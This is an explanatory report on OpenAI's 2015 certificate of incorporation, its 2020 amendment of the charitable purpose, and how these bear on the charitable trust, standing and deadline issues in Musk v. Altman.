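# OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation and its charitable purpose

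## What the 2015 certificate says and how it was amended in 2020

A certificate of incorporation creates a US corporation and states its purpose. Jonathan Levy, acting as incorporator, filed OpenAI's with the Delaware Secretary of State on 8 December 2015, creating OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit from which the maker of ChatGPT grew. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The certificate is short, and most of its eight articles are routine. One article states a charitable purpose, and the directors of a charity have a legal duty to pursue the purpose in its certificate.

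The court in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had in effect turned a charity into a for-profit, closed-source company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware separately reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the terms on which California did not object.

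### The eight articles

The nonprofit's lawyers attached a copy of the certificate to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it used to register as a charity in California. Article First gives the corporation's name, and Article Second gives its registered office in Wilmington and an agent to receive legal papers. Articles Sixth and Seventh state that the corporation has no capital stock and no members. Article Eighth gives Levy's name and address. The arguments of the past few years have mainly been about Article Third and, to a lesser degree, the Fourth and Fifth.

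Article Third has five sentences. The first makes OpenAI a nonprofit that exists only for "charitable and/or educational purposes" as defined by section 501(c)(3), the part of the federal tax code that exempts charities from income tax. Nearly every US charity has a similar sentence. The second sentence is particular to OpenAI and gives its "specific purpose" as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The third states without qualification that the resulting technology "will benefit the public", and promises that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source software is to publish its code under a license that lets anyone use and change it. The fourth sentence states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The fifth allows it to engage in any lawful activity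 open to a Delaware nonprofit, as long as the activity furthers these purposes.

Some of this wording is looser than it first appears. The stated purpose is to fund research, so making grants to university laboratories would have satisfied it. The open-source promise is qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable", and no one in particular is assigned to decide when it applies. Withholding one model would hardly breach that promise, but it is less clear whether a settled policy of releasing nothing would. When the court in *Musk v. Altman* summarized the founding purpose, it quoted the promise without "when applicable". The sentence on private gain is unqualified, but it concerns the corporation's purpose and does not rule out every payment that benefits someone. Charities routinely pay salaries and buy from businesses.

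Article Fourth repeats that OpenAI operates only for the purposes in Article Third and adds the limits that come with tax exemption. OpenAI may not devote a substantial part of its activity to propaganda or lobbying, take part in political campaigns, or do anything that tax law forbids for tax-exempt charities or for charities that receive tax-deductible gifts.

Under Article Fifth, OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE", and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer, a member or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts goes to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose. The recipient could be a charity unrelated to AI, such as a religious one.

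The 2015 certificate omits several things that later became central. It does not mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also does not ban creating or owning a for-profit subsidiary, or set out a procedure for amendment. The founders had thought about AGI and safety. In messages that the court quotes in *Musk v. Altman*, they agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology, but they did not put either point in the certificate.

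### The bylaws, and who could change the purpose

Less than a month later, on 4 January 2016, OpenAI's bylaws took effect. Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules, and they rank below its certificate. OpenAI's bylaws conflict with Article Seventh of the certificate, which rules out members, because they automatically make every director a member until the director leaves the board.

On paper, only these director-members could elect and remove directors or change the bylaws. They also had a vote on selling substantially all the assets, on dissolution and on any amendment to the certificate. A committee of the board could not adopt an amendment to the certificate on its own.

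Since the certificate has no amendment procedure, Delaware's default rule applies. Under section 242 of the General Corporation Law, the governing body of a nonstock corporation adopts a resolution proposing the change, and a majority of the whole body must then vote for it. Members vote only if the certificate requires it. OpenAI's did not, so the member vote in the bylaws was an extra step in which the directors voted again as members. The conflict over membership therefore made little practical difference. The bylaws allowed between one and seven directors, so rewriting the charitable purpose required the votes of at most four people, and donors had no vote.

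The bylaws also cover gifts to OpenAI, which would "retain complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions it receives" unless the board resolved otherwise. This provision matters to the dispute over Musk's donations. But a neighboring section, on grants that the board withdraws, lets OpenAI redirect the money only "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds". Whoever drafted the bylaws evidently thought that a trust could limit the corporation's general freedom to spend.

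OpenAI had probably revised these rules by the end of 2020. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists eight voting directors, one more than the 2016 bylaws permitted, and OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had members.

### What kind of legal thing this is

A nonstock corporation issues no shares, so it has no owners to collect dividends or to sue directors who neglect the business. In an ordinary company, shareholders provide much of the oversight of directors, so a charity without them needs another form of oversight.

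OpenAI, Inc. is a charitable corporation, not a trust in form, though the word "trust" comes up constantly in the disputes. In a charitable trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to hold for a stated charitable purpose, which the trustee cannot change alone. California courts require that the settlor intended to create a trust, that there is property for it to cover, and that its purpose is charitable, as the court explains in *Musk v. Altman*. A charitable corporation owns its property itself. Its certificate, charity law, and tax law limit what it can do, and its board can usually amend the certificate.

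A charitable corporation can also hold a donor's money in trust if the terms of the gift are definite enough to create one. The corporation then has to honor those terms even where its certificate would allow it to spend the money on something else.

Directors of a charity also owe a stricter duty than directors of a business. Not for Private Gain (2025) is an open letter to the two attorneys general from law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. It relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, for this point. The court held that the people who control a charity created for a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is contrary to the certificate and beyond the corporation's legal power, even if directors with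 no personal stake approve it. How much this duty requires depends on the charity's purpose, and "benefit the public" leaves directors a great deal of room.

The state attorney general is the main enforcer. The public benefits from a charity but is too large and scattered to sue, so under *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general protects the public's interests. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and for seeing that charities keep to their certificates. OpenAI answers to both offices because it incorporated in Delaware and holds its charitable assets in California. Whether a donor can also sue is more contested.

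Courts in Delaware and California read a purpose clause by the rules they apply to contracts. Delaware courts give unambiguous words their plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous. California courts admit outside evidence somewhat more readily, whenever it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. OpenAI's announcements, emails and tax filings are not part of its certificate, but they can become evidence of what the certificate means.

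### The for-profit and the April 2020 amendment

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and said it would need to "invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The nonprofit controlled the partnership. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI then moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees into the for-profit, according to company testimony that the court cites in *Musk v. Altman*.

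Thirteen months after that announcement, on 23 April 2020, OpenAI filed an amended certificate with a new purpose clause. Not for Private Gain calls the document the "Articles of Incorporation" and quotes its key phrases. The main changes look like this:

| | 2015 purpose clause | 2020 purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
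| Release of technology | OpenAI will seek to "open source" it for the public benefit when applicable | "distribute" takes the place of "open source" |
| Private gain | Not organized for "the private gain of any person" | Same phrase kept |

The second row is easier to interpret. Open-sourcing is only one way to distribute a technology. According to its 2020 tax return, OpenAI made its new language model GPT-3 available to selected developers that year through a programming interface, and reviewed each of their apps before launch. This distributed the technology while keeping the model itself private. Under the 2015 wording, OpenAI would have had to argue that open-sourcing was not "applicable" to GPT-3, but the 2020 wording made that argument unnecessary.

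The change of specific purpose is harder to assess, because the new clause is both vaguer and more demanding than the old one. The old clause described an activity, and OpenAI could satisfy it by paying for AI research with some public benefit. The new one describes an outcome for the whole of humanity. Not for Private Gain emphasizes this difference, arguing that building AGI is only a means, which the directors must give up if it stops serving the end. It quotes a similar statement from 2019 by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

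The amendment weakened the criticism that OpenAI stopped publishing its models, which is best supported by the 2015 text. It strengthened the objection to the nonprofit losing control over AGI, because the original clause does not mention AGI.

Neither *Not for Private Gain* nor the 2020 return gives a reason for the change, so any explanation has to be inferred from the dates. OpenAI had described its mission in terms of AGI and "all of humanity" since 2018, and its lawyers may well have just been bringing the certificate into line. That would not explain the loss of "open source", but a contract with Microsoft might. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to put $1 billion into the for-profit, and a companion agreement gave it an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year. The court notes in *Musk v. Altman* that the model could not be open source during that year. OpenAI accepted that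 term while its certificate still contained the open-source promise, and removed the promise nine months later. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI removing a clause that had become awkward, but does not prove that this was the reason.

OpenAI also answered "No" on the 2020 return when asked about significant changes to its governing documents. This is less serious than it looks because the form asks about changes since the previous return, which OpenAI had signed in November 2020, after the amendment.

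It is unclear whether the amendment changed the purposes of property OpenAI already held. Article Fifth of the original certificate dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to the purposes in Article Third, which OpenAI rewrote. On one reading, property serves whatever purposes Article Third lawfully contains at the time, but then "irrevocably" has little effect. On another, property that OpenAI received before April 2020 stays tied to the purposes of 2015. A passage from the California Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Holt*, which Not for Private Gain cites for a different point, gives the second reading some support. It says that charities may use contributions only for the purposes for which they received them in trust. Nearly all of Musk's money arrived before the amendment, though the last payment came five months after it.

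### Other statements of OpenAI's purpose

Texts that resemble the purpose clause but are not part of it cause much confusion. The oldest is the blog post that introduced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, three days after the certificate was filed. In phrases that do not appear in the certificate, the post described the goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

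OpenAI reused them when it applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption in September 2016. In the application, which the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* made public in 2024, OpenAI said that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also said that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations, would release software under open-source licenses, and intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The application is more definite than the certificate on each of these points. However, these were plans, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its annual returns, as OpenAI did. The IRS granted the exemption on 3 November 2016 and backdated it to the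 day of incorporation.

The same phrases also appear in OpenAI's California registration form, in a box asking for the organization's "primary activity". The form requires registration within thirty days of first receiving assets, which OpenAI dated to 7 January 2016, but the state received it on 28 August 2017. When the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) urged California's attorney general to consider seeking OpenAI's dissolution, it presented the "primary activity" wording as the nonprofit's "express purpose". The actual purpose clause was in the certificate attached to the form.

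The OpenAI Charter is easily confused with the certificate of incorporation, because lawyers often call such a certificate a charter. OpenAI published the Charter in 2018 as a statement of principles and never filed it as a certificate. In it, OpenAI states its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. The Charter gained some contractual force in 2019, when investors and employees of the for-profit partnership signed agreements that put the partnership's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stake.

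OpenAI has itself conflated the two. Defending its restructuring to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter" had been to "ensure that artificial general intelligence . . . benefits all of humanity". The ellipsis suggests that the quotation comes from the 2018 Charter, where a definition of AGI interrupts the sentence at that point. In a court filing a month earlier, OpenAI claimed that this had been its one mission since December 2015. That may be a fair account of what the founders hoped for, but the certificate did not state this mission until it was amended in 2020, more than four years later.

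OpenAI's annual tax returns each include a short mission statement, which OpenAI can reword whenever it likes. Fortune (2026) printed each year's version, and the programmer Simon Willison compared them line by line. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans, and in 2021 it first referred to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The return for 2020, which OpenAI signed nineteen months after the amendment, still has the old "digital intelligence" wording in the mission box. Elsewhere on that form, OpenAI gave its mission as "the development of" AGI that benefits humanity, which is close to the view that Not for Private Gain rejects.

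OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), which covers the 2023 tax year, gives the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, omits "safely", and its mission matches the phrase from the 2020 purpose clause. The deletion may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change the certificate, whose statement of specific purpose did not include the word in 2015 or 2020.

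## Whether the founding terms restricted the use of Musk's donations

The certificate does not mention Elon Musk or any other donor. In his lawsuits, though, Musk has used the 2015 purpose clause as evidence that he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. If he did, OpenAI may have held the money in trust, and its board could not later set those conditions aside. If he gave without conditions, OpenAI could spend the money on anything its certificate allowed.

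No gift agreement set out any conditions on Musk's donations. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*. Most of it came in quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million went toward office rent. The early gifts went through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and advises the fund on which charities should receive it.

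### The "Founding Agreement"

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) said he had contributed more than $44 million and alleged that he had made a "Founding Agreement" with Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Under the alleged agreement, OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. Musk claimed that the certificate "memorialized in writing" this agreement, and quoted Articles Third and Fifth at length. His other main document was an email exchange from June 2015, in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

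The certificate supports this only loosely, because its qualified open-source promise is weaker than a duty to publish everything that is safe to publish. It also came too late to be the agreement itself. Musk said in his later federal complaint that he had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed. The certificate could still be evidence of what the founders had agreed by then.

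OpenAI responded within a week with a request for special case management, *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), in which its lawyers called the Founding Agreement "a fiction" and argued that the certificate and emails "on their face show no promises to Musk". Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a broader one in federal court that August. Fortune (2024) reported that by October he had still not produced a founding agreement and was again arguing that the certificate reflected such an agreement.

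Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Both sides agreed that no single document contained such a contract, and the judge did not accept that emails sent between 2015 and 2019 formed one. She allowed Musk to continue with a claim for breach of an implied contract, meaning one shown by the parties' conduct, but he gave it up in October 2025 when the court made him choose between it and a claim for unjust enrichment. After that, the founding terms mattered mainly to the charitable trust claim. A trust does not require a bargain, so Musk no longer had to show that OpenAI had promised him anything in exchange for his money.

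### The 2017 assurances and Brockman's notes

The most vivid evidence for Musk comes from the autumn of 2017, when the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for AGI and were arguing over a new corporate structure. On 20 September Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

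Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes in the lawsuit. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself in the notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting in November, he wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, "truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk by converting it without him.

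These notes are strong evidence on whether Brockman was honest with Musk, but weaker evidence of the terms on which Musk gave. The January 2026 ruling relies on them mainly for the fraud claim. By OpenAI's account, the quarterly gifts stopped in August 2017, before any of the assurances. Roughly $28 million had arrived by the time Musk left the board in February 2018, nearly all of it before Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic. After leaving, Musk contributed just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. He needs evidence from 2015 and 2016 to show that the $28 million came with conditions.

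The September email could even weaken Musk's case, because a donor who believed that OpenAI was already bound to remain a nonprofit would not obviously need to demand a firm commitment to it. Musk can answer that he was asking the others to reaffirm a commitment they were about to break, and his complaint describes the exchange that way.

In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saw OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in the gifts and was guessing at the donors' intentions, but he had no reason to favor Musk.

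### OpenAI's case

OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, argued that Musk had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes. Donors gave OpenAI about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020, and a little over a quarter of that came from Musk. OpenAI argued that his gifts were subject only to the limits that applied to every donor's, which were set out in its certificate and other public documents. It also argued that the restrictions listed in Musk's latest complaint were the same commitments found in the certificate and the OpenAI Charter. If Musk relied on the Charter, its date weakened his case, because OpenAI published it in 2018, after he had given most of his money.

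OpenAI also pointed to its tax returns and audited accounts, which reported no donations with restrictions of this kind. Musk had access to them and did not object. This is good evidence against a special condition that went beyond the certificate, but poor evidence against one that matched it. The IRS instructions that OpenAI cited define a donor's restriction as one "more specific than" the limits in a charity's own articles or bylaws, so OpenAI would have had no reason to report a condition that repeated its purpose clause. These records are also weaker evidence because OpenAI classified the gifts itself.

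OpenAI also argued that Musk had no power to attach binding restrictions to the donor-advised funds' donations, because he no longer owned the money once the funds had it. It added that there was no evidence that the funds or YC.org had attached any restrictions themselves.

While the founders were looking for capital, Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI has argued since its first filing that Musk supported a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it. In February 2025, during the lawsuit, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which OpenAI called inconsistent with his trust claim. A donor can set a condition and later want to break it, so neither proposal disproves that Musk set one, but both make it harder to believe that he considered OpenAI's nonprofit status untouchable. However, the court also noted that Musk insisted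 throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

OpenAI could also have argued that, because of the words "when applicable", even a gift tied to the purpose clause would not have required it to publish any particular model. It quoted the phrase in the background to its motion but did not use it in its argument against the trust.

### General purposes or a specific purpose

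A charitable trust requires an intent to create it, property for it to cover and a charitable purpose. Money is clearly property. Musk also counted his time, advice and reputation as contributions, but OpenAI argued that nobody can hold another person's labor in trust. Research to benefit the public is clearly a charitable purpose. The parties dispute whether Musk gave for a purpose definite enough to create a trust, which is closely tied to his intent.

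Both sides relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law that courts often follow. Under its section 28, an outright gift to a charitable institution for its "general purposes" is charitable but does not create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", does. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a research hospital. With no instructions, the hospital can spend it on nurses, a new roof or a laboratory. If the gift is to support medical research, the hospital cannot spend it on a new roof for the maternity ward. The gift is restricted even though medical research is already part of the hospital's mission.

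One of Musk's gifts does look restricted to a specific use. He gave OpenAI some Tesla cars and named the four employees who should have them, and OpenAI gave those employees the cars as bonuses. His cash donations are harder to classify. Limiting them to "AI research" would have ruled out almost nothing at OpenAI, which existed to fund that research, so whether they were meaningfully restricted depends on his two alleged terms.

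If the open-source term allows an exception only for safety, as Musk alleged in 2024, it removes discretion that the certificate gives OpenAI. That would make it a real restriction, much like the one on the hospital, but the certificate cannot prove it because the certificate contains a looser version. The term about remaining a nonprofit has the same problem. OpenAI, Inc. has always been a nonprofit, so the term helps Musk only if it means something more, for instance that the nonprofit would not move its technology into a for-profit, and the certificate does not address that. Terms that closely follow the certificate are therefore easier to prove, but they seem to add less to it.

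OpenAI cited several decisions to argue that terms like these give a particular donor nothing to enforce. In *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, a 2023 Connecticut case, the court held that the only limit on a gift for an organization's general purposes is that the organization must use it to further the duties in its charter or articles. That limit applies to every charitable gift.

### The March 2025 and January 2026 rulings

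The federal court considered twice before trial whether Musk's donations had created a trust. Musk first asked it to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued, which required him to show that he was likely to win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), calling the question of the trust "a toss-up". She found Musk's emails "highly suggestive" and disagreed with OpenAI's claim that no evidence showed it had solicited his donations subject to these commitments. But there was no gift document, and there was evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

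In that order, the judge quoted the 2015 purpose clause to assess what the public would gain from an injunction if a trust existed, not to decide whether one did. She concluded that, if so, the public would benefit from stopping a transfer that put those purposes at risk. Some commentary overlooked that condition. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted a more careful reading by the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who said there "might well be a charitable trust" but the court needed more evidence. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was more skeptical. She told Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit converts. That is right for an ordinary gift, but a trust can bind a charity without a contract, so her point does not defeat Musk's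 claim.

By January 2026 the judge had much more evidence, including Brockman's notes. OpenAI was now seeking summary judgment, so Musk only had to show that a reasonable jury could find for him when the evidence was viewed in his favor. He testified at his deposition that he had attached the two terms, and the court found a genuine dispute about whether he had. It also rejected OpenAI's main legal argument, holding that no case law requires a donor to add further conditions where the gift "already aligns with the mission of an organization". A gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though such research is central to what the hospital does, and the court thought the same was true of a condition that OpenAI remain open source and a nonprofit.

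The comparison is only partly convincing. The gift to the hospital excludes the hospital's other work, whereas a condition that OpenAI keep to its own stated purposes excludes nothing OpenAI was entitled to do. The court's reasoning works better if Musk's terms were stricter than the certificate, but the court did not separate the two possibilities or discuss *Derblom*. It also declined to consider Musk's argument that the rule on general-purpose gifts applies to members of the public and not to a charity's founders, which would have avoided the problem. The judge called that argument "novel, and unsupported".

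A California statute on charitable solicitations gave Musk another possible basis for a trust. It requires a charity to use contributions for the purposes it declared when it asked for them, so Musk would not have needed to set his own terms. OpenAI replied that the statute does not cover requests to a charity's own members, and that Musk had admitted to being a member until February 2018. This argument depends on the bylaws' membership rule, which conflicts with the certificate. When they filed their trial briefs, the two sides still disputed whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" the donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute*.

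No factfinder has decided whether Musk attached these terms to his gifts or whether the gifts created a trust. The trial verdict rested on other grounds.

### What the April 2020 amendment could change

Musk made his last payment on 14 September 2020, after the amendment. By then he was contributing only to the monthly rent. If those payments were roughly even, about $1.3 million of his $38 million came after the amendment. For the rest, the issue is whether a charity can change the purposes of gifts it has already received.

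If Musk attached his own terms, the amendment should not affect his earlier gifts. If he attached none, the authorities support different answers. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the California Supreme Court treated all of a charitable corporation's assets as held in trust for the purposes declared in its articles. Together with the passage from *Holt* on how charities may use contributions, this suggests that money given before April 2020 remained subject to the 2015 clause, including its promise on open source. OpenAI also cited *Pacific Home*, but only to show that such duties apply to all donations and give Musk no special rights.

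*Oberly*, the Delaware decision on the duties of a charity's directors, is more favorable to OpenAI. It describes a founder's gift as going "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes", within the limits of its certificate and bylaws. If that means the current version of the certificate, the amendment changed the purposes of earlier donations as well as later ones. The passages OpenAI quoted from these cases don't address a charity that changes its purposes after accepting a gift, and neither the March 2025 nor the January 2026 ruling mentions the amendment.

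Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor quoted by Meyer, takes a stricter view of such changes, saying that a nonprofit is only supposed to be able to change its purpose "when the original purpose is defunct". He was discussing the planned conversion, but the same rule would cast doubt on the 2020 amendment, because funding AI research was not a defunct purpose in 2020. Delaware's procedure for amending a certificate has no such condition, so OpenAI could accept that the rule applies to money it holds in trust but deny that it limits amendments to the certificate.

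## Who could enforce the charitable purpose, and by when

Even if Musk attached conditions to his gifts, he needed the right to enforce them and had to sue before the deadline. Donors usually have no such right, because courts have worried that charities would waste money on lawsuits if people other than the attorney general could sue them.

OpenAI argued in its motion for summary judgment that Musk had not given to it directly, and that he would lack standing even if he had. His cash had reached OpenAI through YC.org and the donor-advised funds, and OpenAI regarded those organizations as the donors. Musk argued that he had created a charitable trust, and that the person who creates a trust can enforce it.

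### The precedents on donors

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court let a minority of the college's trustees sue to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The court reasoned partly that leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. It also extended standing to anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. It still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it was mainly concerned about suits by the general public, because trustees are few and already responsible for the charity.

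*Holt* would have helped Musk more if he had sued while he was on OpenAI's board. He left in 2018, so he had to rely on being a donor. Justice Traynor remarked in *Holt* that donors who direct their contributions to particular charitable purposes have an "interest" in the trust, but that remark is not binding because the court did not need it to decide the case.

A donor won standing in *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic science research. If UCLA did not meet the donor's conditions, the chair would move to another California medical school. UCLA took the money but did not appoint anyone qualified. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue. A California appeals court held that "in this type of case" the attorney general's power did not stop the donor from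 enforcing the terms of its own trust. This is probably Musk's best precedent, but that donor had a contract with specific terms and a fallback recipient, and Musk had no gift agreement.

Section 391 of the second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, listed the people who could enforce a charitable trust and expressly excluded the settlor. Section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, added the settlor, and a comment explains that a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purposes. *Holt* had relied on the second edition, so OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change.

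### Why the judge let Musk sue

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had found Musk's standing sufficient at an earlier stage, "given the modern trend in that direction". In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she held that he had standing both as a settlor and through his special interest in the trust. She wrote that California courts regularly use the third edition of the Restatement of Trusts, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring them to adopt it one provision at a time. California's Probate Code also ties the state's trust law to the common law as it develops.

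This is a reasonable prediction of what California's highest court would do, but its support is weaker than the judge's confident tone suggests. One decision she quoted, *Carne v. Worthington*, holds only that courts "may look to" the third edition "for guidance". Her second ground also depended largely on the first, because Musk's special interest came mostly from his being the settlor.

OpenAI's argument about the donor-advised funds relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued over fees he considered excessive. The court held that he lacked standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered an injury of their own. Pinkert had kept a right to advise on where his donations went, but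 not on the money that paid the fees, so the fees took nothing he still had a right to.

The judge found Musk's case different from *Pinkert*. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its charges, while Musk was suing the recipient charity for breaking the terms of the gift. Musk had also used his right to advise, and no party could identify a time when a fund or YC.org had failed to pass his money on. The trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B. Research* as a case about a restricted gift. The judge added that a ruling for OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

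OpenAI's best objection to this ruling is that Musk may not have been the settlor. A settlor normally gives their own property, and Musk gave up ownership of the money when he made what his agreements called "unconditional and irrevocable" transfers to the funds. If the funds' gifts to OpenAI created a trust for open-source research, the funds seem to have been its settlors. The judge named Musk as the settlor in a footnote because he had created the trust, but that assumes the point in dispute. She also counted a retained "right to advise" in his favor. The fund agreements she cited let him advise Vanguard and Fidelity on where to send the money, which is different from having a say in how OpenAI used it.

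The judge's reasons are mainly practical. Everyone involved treated the money as Musk's donation, and neither Vanguard nor Fidelity had any reason to sue over OpenAI's structure. Those are good reasons to want donors like Musk to have standing, but they do not make donors the legal owners of what they gave.

OpenAI also argued that a California statute on who may sue over charitable assets did not apply to it because it is a Delaware corporation, and the law of the state of incorporation normally governs a corporation's internal affairs. The judge rejected this too, because OpenAI had its main office and charitable assets in California and the alleged breach happened there.

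### The deadlines

A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed period in which to sue. In this case each period started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) gives the periods that the judge set for the three claims that went to trial:

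| Claim | Against | Period | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk's unjust enrichment claim had the shortest filing period because he based it on an implied agreement, and California allows two years for suits over unwritten obligations. Under section 12596 of the state's Government Code, California's attorney general has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust.

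### What Musk knew, and when

Musk testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly gifts that year. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit, and Musk did not reply. Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk again did not reply. Five days later, after OpenAI had published the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make it clear that Musk had no financial stake in the for-profit. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment that July. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

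All of this happened before August 2021. It also happened before February 2021, so Musk would have had much the same problem if he had included these claims in his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, and not withdrawn it.

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman's March 2019 message described a company whose investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. In its January 2026 order, the court found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit.

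Musk said Microsoft's third investment made the breach clear to him. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in exchange for returns of up to $60 billion, a cap that would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Musk said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not seemed like a problem to him, and his lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the third was a "horse of a different color". Reports of the trial differ on whether Musk dated his discovery to late 2022 or to 2023, but all three claims would have been in time with either date.

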